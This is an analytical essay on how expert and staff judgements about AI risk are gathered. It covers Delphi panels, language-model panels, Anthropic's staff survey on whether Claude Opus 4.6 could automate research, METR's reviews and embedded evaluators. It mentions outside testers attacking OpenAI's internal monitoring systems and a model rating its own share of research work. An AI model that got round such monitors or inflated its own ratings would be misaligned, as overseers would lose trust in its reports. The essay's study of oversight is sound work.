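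The panelists also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. This draws on their knowledge, but people often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. Everyone could also pick their top three concerns from the whole list, which provides a rough check. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these top concerns but only 20th by severity, so in this case the specialists seem to have been less worried than the panel as a whole. The two questions differ in other ways, though, and the researchers suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field more salient.

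The hypothetical institute could not use the 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks, because it is asking about a single attack that costs $10 billion and the figure includes autonomous weapons and engineered viruses. The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion attack had to round up or down.

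### Who sat on the Delphi panel

The experts also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven types of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, suppliers of computing power or data, governance bodies such as regulators, users, and affected stakeholders. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks.

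Some of the raters belonged to the groups they were rating. The study's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists risk practitioners from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and policymakers from national governments. Officials might have played down the responsibility of governments, though if any did, they did not bring the median down. They might also have exaggerated it, because a regulator that experts hold responsible for a risk has a good argument for a larger budget.

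The published ratings can't settle this because the main report doesn't separate panelists from industry, government and academia. The website breaks down the results by actor, but those pages show how the panel rated each type of actor, not how panelists of that type answered. The researchers have put their data online. If the data include affiliations, someone else could compare the groups, although they would be tiny for some risks, which had 34 raters in total.

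Few affected people could qualify to take part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or AI policy, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm decides would count as an affected stakeholder but not as an expert, so people who study her situation rate her vulnerability. That is reasonable for an expert panel, but a sponsor who wants to know what she thinks has to ask her separately. The researchers suggest that a future study could re-weight its sample to represent stakeholder groups better.

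The researchers emailed experts from their own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents must have come through a public form or professional networks. Recruiting through colleagues creates the same risk of correlated errors as in FRI's adversarial collaboration.

The paper lists about 180 authors besides its core team of five, and says that many of the authors took part as experts. Authorship is easy to give and a fair reward for several hours of unpaid work. But the paper also argues that voluntary action by developers is insufficient and that the risks call for urgent action. An expert who rated the risks as small might hesitate to sign those conclusions, and a reader who sees 180 names on the paper may take them for support from outside the study. The researchers state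 that no author with competing interests helped to design or analyse the study. This rule is a useful safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it leaves open whether any of the designers also gave ratings.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to the researchers did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Two of the bank's staff also joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in an Australian trade publication. If both gave a probability 20 points higher than they otherwise would, they would raise the average by 0.2 points for a risk with 163 raters and by 1.2 points for one with 34. Nothing suggests that they did, and 1.2 points is small compared with the study's confidence intervals, which for weapons and cyberattacks run from 15.1%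 to 27.5%. The bank's review of the design deserves more attention, since a change to the questions affects all 272 answers. The researchers could settle whether the review influenced the study by publishing the bank's comments and what they changed in response.

They also argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity protects an employee who wants to be more candid than her employer, but it also protects one who wants to help her employer, because nobody can ask her to justify her answer.

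### The IDEA protocol in cyber-risk models

The two 2025 cyber-risk studies (Murray and colleagues' methodology paper and its companion on AI misuse) used a modified Delphi procedure called the *IDEA protocol*, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and privately writes down an estimate. The group then discusses the reasons for the estimates, each expert privately revises their own, and the integrator combines the revised figures.

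Suppose the invented institute's five panelists start with private estimates of 1%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 12%. In the discussion, the economist who studies cyber losses explains why she counts each attack separately, and the panelist who said 12% realises that he has been adding up the losses from several attacks. He lowers his estimate to 5%, and the panelist who said 1% raises theirs to 2%. The mean falls from 5% to 3.8%. Nobody has to back down in front of the others, and the integrator can see who changed their estimate and ask them why.

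Panelists make their first estimates privately so that they don't anchor on whoever speaks first, and revise them privately so that they can resist a confident colleague without having to argue. Keeping both sets of numbers also lets the integrator compare them if a panelist turns out to have had a role she shouldn't have had, as the testing specialist did when she interviewed the stakeholders.

But the protocol starts when the panel starts, so it doesn't require a panelist who interviews stakeholders to write down an estimate before the first interview. Her private first estimate may therefore already reflect what they told her.

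The protocol also does not protect the panel from the modellers who set up the task. They choose the attack scenario, the indicators of what AI systems can do, and the briefing that everyone reads. All five private estimates depend on these choices, so if the briefing exaggerates how well AI systems can hack, the estimates will all tend to be too high.

Even the number of steps in a scenario can matter. Imagine a type of attack that succeeds 6.25% of the time without AI. One modeller divides it into four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and another into two steps with a 25% chance each. Both give 6.25% overall. Now suppose a panelist tends to think that AI makes each step a fifth more likely to succeed. With four steps, the attack's chance of success becomes

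0.6⁴ ≈ 13.0%,

while with two steps it becomes

0.3² = 9.0%.

The panelist has the same opinion of AI in both cases, and the difference comes from the diagram. An ideal panelist would scale the improvement to the size of the step, but people asked for dozens of such numbers may well not. Small shared errors also compound. If everyone overstates each of four probabilities by a tenth, their product is 46% too high.

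A modelling team can check for this by asking the panel for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. If the steps multiply to 13% but the panel's direct estimate is 6%, someone should find out why before publishing either figure. Another way would be to give half the panel a scenario from a second team, but that requires more experts, who are hard to find.

### Too few people who know both fields

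After their workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported that few people know both a risk domain and AI development. Someone who has investigated real cyberattacks may not know what next year's AI models will be able to do, and an engineer who builds those models may never have seen how criminals launder a ransom. A panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks needs both kinds of knowledge, preferably in the same people, because it has to judge how AI changes cyberattacks.

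Such people also have limited time, and more ambitious risk models need more estimates from them. Jackson and colleagues discuss *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates for them from experts. If an event depends on three others, each of which either happens or doesn't, the experts have to supply its probability for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations. With six such causes, they have to supply 64 probabilities.

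Four of the eleven people who wrote the workshop paper, including Murray, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and Murray led the 2025 methodology paper too. This overlap is expected, because leaving these people out would weaken a panel. But a sponsor who finds that a workshop, a Delphi study and a risk model agree should check how many people contributed to all three.

The strongest practical argument for letting the same person interview stakeholders and sit on the expert panel is that qualified people are scarce. If only six people in a country can follow what a developer's engineer says about an unreleased model, and three of them work for developers, a rule that no interviewer may sit on the panel could leave the institute with an interviewer or a panel that lacks the necessary expertise. Either could do more damage than an estimate biased by the overlap.

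However, the argument supports using the expert's knowledge more than counting her estimate. If panelists each err by about 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula gives an error of about 6.6 points for the average of five panelists and 6.9 for the average of four. Losing one panelist therefore raises the error by about 0.3 points if she knows roughly what the others know. If she knows something they don't, she can tell them without voting, as the "resource experts" do in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scheme. Overlap is easiest to justify when the panel would otherwise have one or two members, or when her knowledge is judgement she can't put into a briefing. A sponsor who makes that case should name the people it tried to recruit instead, or at least say how many it approached.

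### Panels of language models

Several groups have tried using language models in place of experts who lack the time to take part. The 2025 cyber-risk studies used simulated experts for most of their risk models, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) goes further by using language models as both the panelists and the mediator who passes information between them. A study that would take human experts months could take very little time this way, and nobody would have to both interview a stakeholder and judge the forecast.

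An organiser can test such a panel on questions with known answers, such as how well an AI system did on a set of hacking problems, or compare it with a human panel. Both tests are worth doing but are less demanding than they sound. A correlation between the panel's estimates and the true values shows that the panel ranks the problems correctly by difficulty, but the correlation would still be perfect if every estimate were twice the true value. Agreement with human experts is reassuring only if the model hasn't learned its answer from what such experts have published.

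Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives some idea of how serious that problem could be. He put the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models, compared with 23.0 for the researchers.

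Kauk thinks the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. They probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and choices that developers made in training. He found references to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of the models' explanations. Treating the models as independent experts would give their average answer of 10.2% a standard error of 0.3 points (the standard deviation of 4.6 divided by the square root of 241), which is implausibly small for a question on which human experts disagree so widely.

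The models' median also equals the human median in the latest AI Impacts survey. If the models learned their answer partly from earlier surveys of the same profession, a sponsor who presented this match as confirmation would be counting the researchers' opinions twice.

Using a single model with different personas makes the problem worse. Suppose a gap in the training data has left the model with an error *b* on some question, and that each persona adds a separate random error *e*. Every simulated expert then answers with the truth plus *b* plus their own *e*. For *n* personas, the variance of the average error is

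σ_b² + σ_e²/*n*.

Adding personas reduces the error from *e* but not from *b*. If *b* has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models that the institute might have chosen, and *e* has one of 4 points, the average of five personas typically errs by 10.2 points, and the average of a hundred by 10.0. But the integrator sees only the spread between the personas. From five answers with a standard deviation of about 4 points, she would calculate a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points.

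The mediator adds to the problem if it runs on the same model as the panelists. If all five panelists forget about insurance, a human facilitator may notice, but this mediator is likely to miss it too. The discussion can then reduce the spread of answers without reducing *b*, and the panel will look more reliable after each round.

Mixing models from different developers should help somewhat, since their training differs, but Kauk's results suggest that it may not help much, and perhaps less each year. Estimates from models released before March 2026 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 3.4 for newer models. The choice of models can also shift the answer. In his statistical model, a typical system costing $0.03 per million units of input text gave 7.0%, and one costing $16 gave 13.2%. Price is only a rough guide to capability, so the expensive models aren't necessarily right.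 An institute that picks its panel after seeing such figures could choose its result as easily as a recruiter who knows every candidate's opinion.

Language models are more useful for testing the assessment itself. Before asking anyone to spend a month on it, the invented institute could give a model two versions of the briefing, or the same attack divided into two steps and into four, and run each version a hundred times. If the answers differ a lot, the modellers should review the wording. The comparison would be informative even if the model's probabilities were badly wrong, because the same error *b* affects both versions and largely cancels out when the institute subtracts one probability from the other.

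## Elicitation inside AI developers

AI developers employ many of the experts whom outside panels can't recruit, and those experts can use models that nobody else has seen. But roles also overlap most here. One company may employ the people who build a model, write the questions they answer about its capabilities, interpret their answers and decide whether the model has crossed a safety threshold. If the model has crossed one, the company also has to pay for stronger safeguards and perhaps accept a delay.

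Among AI developers, Anthropic has published the most about how it elicits judgments from its own staff. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for more capable models, and one threshold concerns AI research and development (R&D). A model that can do much of the company's research could help to build its successor sooner, leaving less time to check that each new model is safe. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a staff survey that informed a similar decision about safeguards, so outsiders cannot compare their practice with Anthropic's.

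### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic listed an internal staff survey alongside research tasks it had set the model. By Opus 4.6, in early 2026, Claude was doing so well on most such tasks that the results could not rule anything out, and the survey became the main evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened.

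The key question Anthropic put to sixteen employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

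One of the five never directly answered the question. METR wrote that Anthropic should have reported one missing answer and fifteen answers below 50%, and it expected the company to correct this.

Anthropic used the survey to decide against the stricter protections that its policy calls AI Safety Level 4. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model under Level 3, but was alarmed that it had relied on its own employees once the formal tests stopped working.

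The answers were too coarse for that job. All sixteen employees would have ticked "unlikely" whether they put the probability at 1% or 40%. A company might accept a 1% chance that its model can replace a researcher, but take expensive precautions if the chance were 40%.

The sample of sixteen was also small. If 17% of all Anthropic's researchers thought replacement likely, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. So even if Anthropic had chosen the sixteen at random and none had thought replacement likely, the survey couldn't have ruled out a sizeable minority who did.

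Like an interviewer who questions only the forecasts that surprise her, the follow-up checked only one side's answers. Suppose four of sixteen employees think replacement is likely and twelve don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company asks only those six to clarify, and all of them answer honestly, it corrects those three mistakes but misses the employee who thinks replacement is likely and ticked the wrong box, so it counts three. If it asks everyone, it counts the correct four. One-sided questioning can understate concern in this way even when nobody is pressured.

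METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think that they involved strong pressure, but it worried that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Employees could also easily infer from the form which answer the company expected. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", it described their answers as a main input to the decision, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

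METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. For future surveys it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, a description of how long each person had used the model, and either an option such as "below 1%" or the freedom to enter any percentage.

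A verdict on one model can also carry over to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Reusing the earlier verdict is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake about the more capable model then affects both decisions.

### How much faster do employees think they work?

Anthropic's staff have also estimated how much Claude helps them. According to SmarterX, the sixteen people in the Opus 4.6 survey reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. If only one person reported 700%, the average for the other fifteen was about 115%.

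Later figures were higher. gentic.news reports that 130 research staff answered a poll in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times their usual output with Claude Mythos Preview. In October, users of the company's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double the figure from a few months earlier.

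Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. Employees had answered informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, without much effort. A faster employee also doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose that employees correctly say they work twelve times as fast, but staff work originally took only half of a project's time and the other half was spent waiting for computers to run experiments. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

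People may also misjudge how much they gain from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. This suggests that what people have read about such surveys affects how they answer, though it doesn't prove that the other groups were wrong.

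A company can check the answers against its recorded work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. That condition is doubtful because an AI system can produce a lot of unneeded code. Kwa also said that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Reporting that disagreement is more useful to readers than a compromise figure would have been.

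### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which is based on ratings of the work itself rather than employees' impressions. According to the index, the share of the company's AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was assessing its own role. The company also chose the scale, supplied the records and published the result.

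People already use the index for forecasting. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027. A rating error that grew with each new model would make that milestone look closer than it is.

The low February figure is some evidence that the rater seldom credits Claude with leading tasks that people led. If it had made that mistake on one in ten of those tasks, February's share would have come out at about 10% or more. But the rater may be less reliable on August's work, because newer models might write longer plans and more confident summaries, which it could mistake for leadership. If the rater credited Claude with leading a tenth of the human-led tasks in August and made no other errors, a true share of about 18% would have appeared as 26%.

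An outside rater could test this by drawing tasks at random from both months, removing the dates and the original ratings, and deciding who led each one. The rater would need to see the whole record, including instructions given in meetings. With 100 tasks from August, the 95% margin of error on a share of 26% would be about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to show if the true share were 10%. Reducing the margin to about 4 points would take 400 tasks.

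METR (2026) did something similar on a small scale in a study of time savings from coding agents. It used a language model to estimate how long tasks would take without AI, then compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. The model was usually within a factor of two or three. Four employees had supplied 26 of the human estimates by judging their own work, so those weren't independent either. For the index, people shouldn't rate tasks they did themselves.

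The outside rater should also ask what counts as one task. Suppose that Claude leads 26 tasks of one hour each and people lead 74 tasks of four hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. Both figures are correct, but the company should not be free to choose between them after seeing the results. The same version of the rating model should score both months, because otherwise a change of rater could look like a change in the work.

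### Who decides that the line has been crossed

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited METR to examine the claim. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found it noticeably less confident in that rating, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished one model from the next.

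METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of training, internal surveys by team and about fifteen interviews with key staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, although it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

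Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed its line. METR had three more months of data, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in August. But with an estimate of 1.9 and a range that includes 2, a company can wait if its rule is to act only on proof that it has crossed the line, and should act now if its rule is to act unless it can prove that it hasn't. Someone needs to choose between these rules before the estimate arrives, preferably someone who won't bear the cost of the safeguards.

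For now, Anthropic makes that choice. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would report on where it stands against its policy. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

No outsider could have produced the figure of 1.9 from public information. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues more generally that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

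Some of Anthropic's critics agree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls surveys of employees, managers and leaders one of the best current ways to measure that speed-up, especially for models that aren't public. It criticizes Anthropic's fourfold figure as too vague for outsiders to interpret.

Insiders also see failures that benchmarks don't record, as when an engineer spends a week correcting Claude's experiments. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic gave it examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence that the risk was low.

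But she also works for the company, so saying that the model has crossed the line may delay a release that her colleagues have worked on for months, and any shares she owns could lose value. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* said could be the largest ever. A high estimate of Claude's usefulness, on the other hand, makes the product look good. It is most convenient for a developer if its model greatly helps its researchers but can't replace any of them, which is what the sixteen employees reported. That may well have been true of Opus 4.6, but their answers alone can't show it.

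Resignations can also bias a survey of a company's employees. Several researchers quit AI companies in 2026 and warned about the dangers of the technology. If the most worried employees leave, the next survey will show less concern even though nobody has changed their mind.

These incentives are a reason to leave the final judgment to others, but insiders' knowledge is still useful. The engineer can act as a "resource expert" who hands over the records and explains why the model failed, and she can give a probability as stakeholder input. People who don't depend on the release should then decide what the evidence implies for the threshold. Incentives can still affect which failures she mentions, but another person can check a record of an experiment more easily than a number between 0% and 50%.

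### Guards within the company

Anonymous answers help an employee who fears that her manager will blame her for a delay. With only sixteen respondents, though, a comment about a particular experiment can identify its writer. Anonymity also prevents the company from clearing up a misreading, which Anthropic gave as its reason for contacting five of the sixteen. A collector outside the company could solve both problems by holding the names, asking all sixteen the same clarifying question and passing on only the answers.

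Having a safety team collect the forecasts instead of the product team is easier, and it takes the job away from the person with the most direct interest in the launch date. But both teams work for the same company and may hold shares in it. The change would help most with the wording of forms, since someone who isn't waiting for a release has less reason to title a form after the threshold the company hopes to rule out.

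Separate internal reviewers examine the argument once the answers are in. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's 2025 report on sabotage risk from its models, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of that review as well as interviews with key employees. This lets an outsider see the internal reviewers' unedited objections. An internal reviewer can find a missing answer like the one in the Opus 4.6 survey, but can't easily replace a question that sixteen people have already answered.

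External reviewers have less to lose, but they still have ties to developers. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, and it needs their cooperation for future studies. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It didn't use the veto and made no redactions, but METR knew about the veto while writing. The review came out in May, long after the release, which was too late to affect the decision this survey had informed, though it could improve the next survey.

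For the November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement where it would otherwise have relied on Anthropic's.

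Publishing dissent is easy by comparison. Anthropic could have published all sixteen employees' original answers without names, along with the reasons the five gave before and after the messages. Readers could then have judged whether the five had misunderstood. But employees have to feel safe before they will disagree. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, but even if OpenAI is right, staff who believe their former colleagues will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

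### Embedded evaluators, auditors and the EU code

Two promises from September 2026 could bring outsiders closer to these decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

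Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports a stricter test of independence, which requires that an evaluator hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it. Accenture would fail that test, and METR would seem to pass.

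On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access still need permission to publish.

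OpenAI had moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the following weeks. According to METR, OpenAI had already let one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring systems. That exercise tested software and did not examine how the company collects its employees' judgements.

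Staff surveys don't appear in any of the published terms, but an assessment of "safety practices" could include one. METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices also seems broad enough to cover how the company words a questionnaire or follows up an answer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which is a stronger protection because an employee may talk differently when a manager knows about the conversation. The November study, the closest outside look at Anthropic's staff estimates so far, began before the pledge and was separate from it.

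The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists expert interviews and panels, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research as examples of ways to gather information about a systemic risk, and developers can choose among them. The code is stricter about external evaluation. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

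But those evaluators test the model, and the code has no rule against one employee consulting stakeholders, sitting on the expert panel and writing up the result. Anthropic could meet the requirement for outside testing and still settle a threshold with another survey of sixteen of its employees. An embedded evaluator could keep most of the last survey's faults from recurring by reading the questionnaire before anyone answers it and receiving the original answers when the company does.
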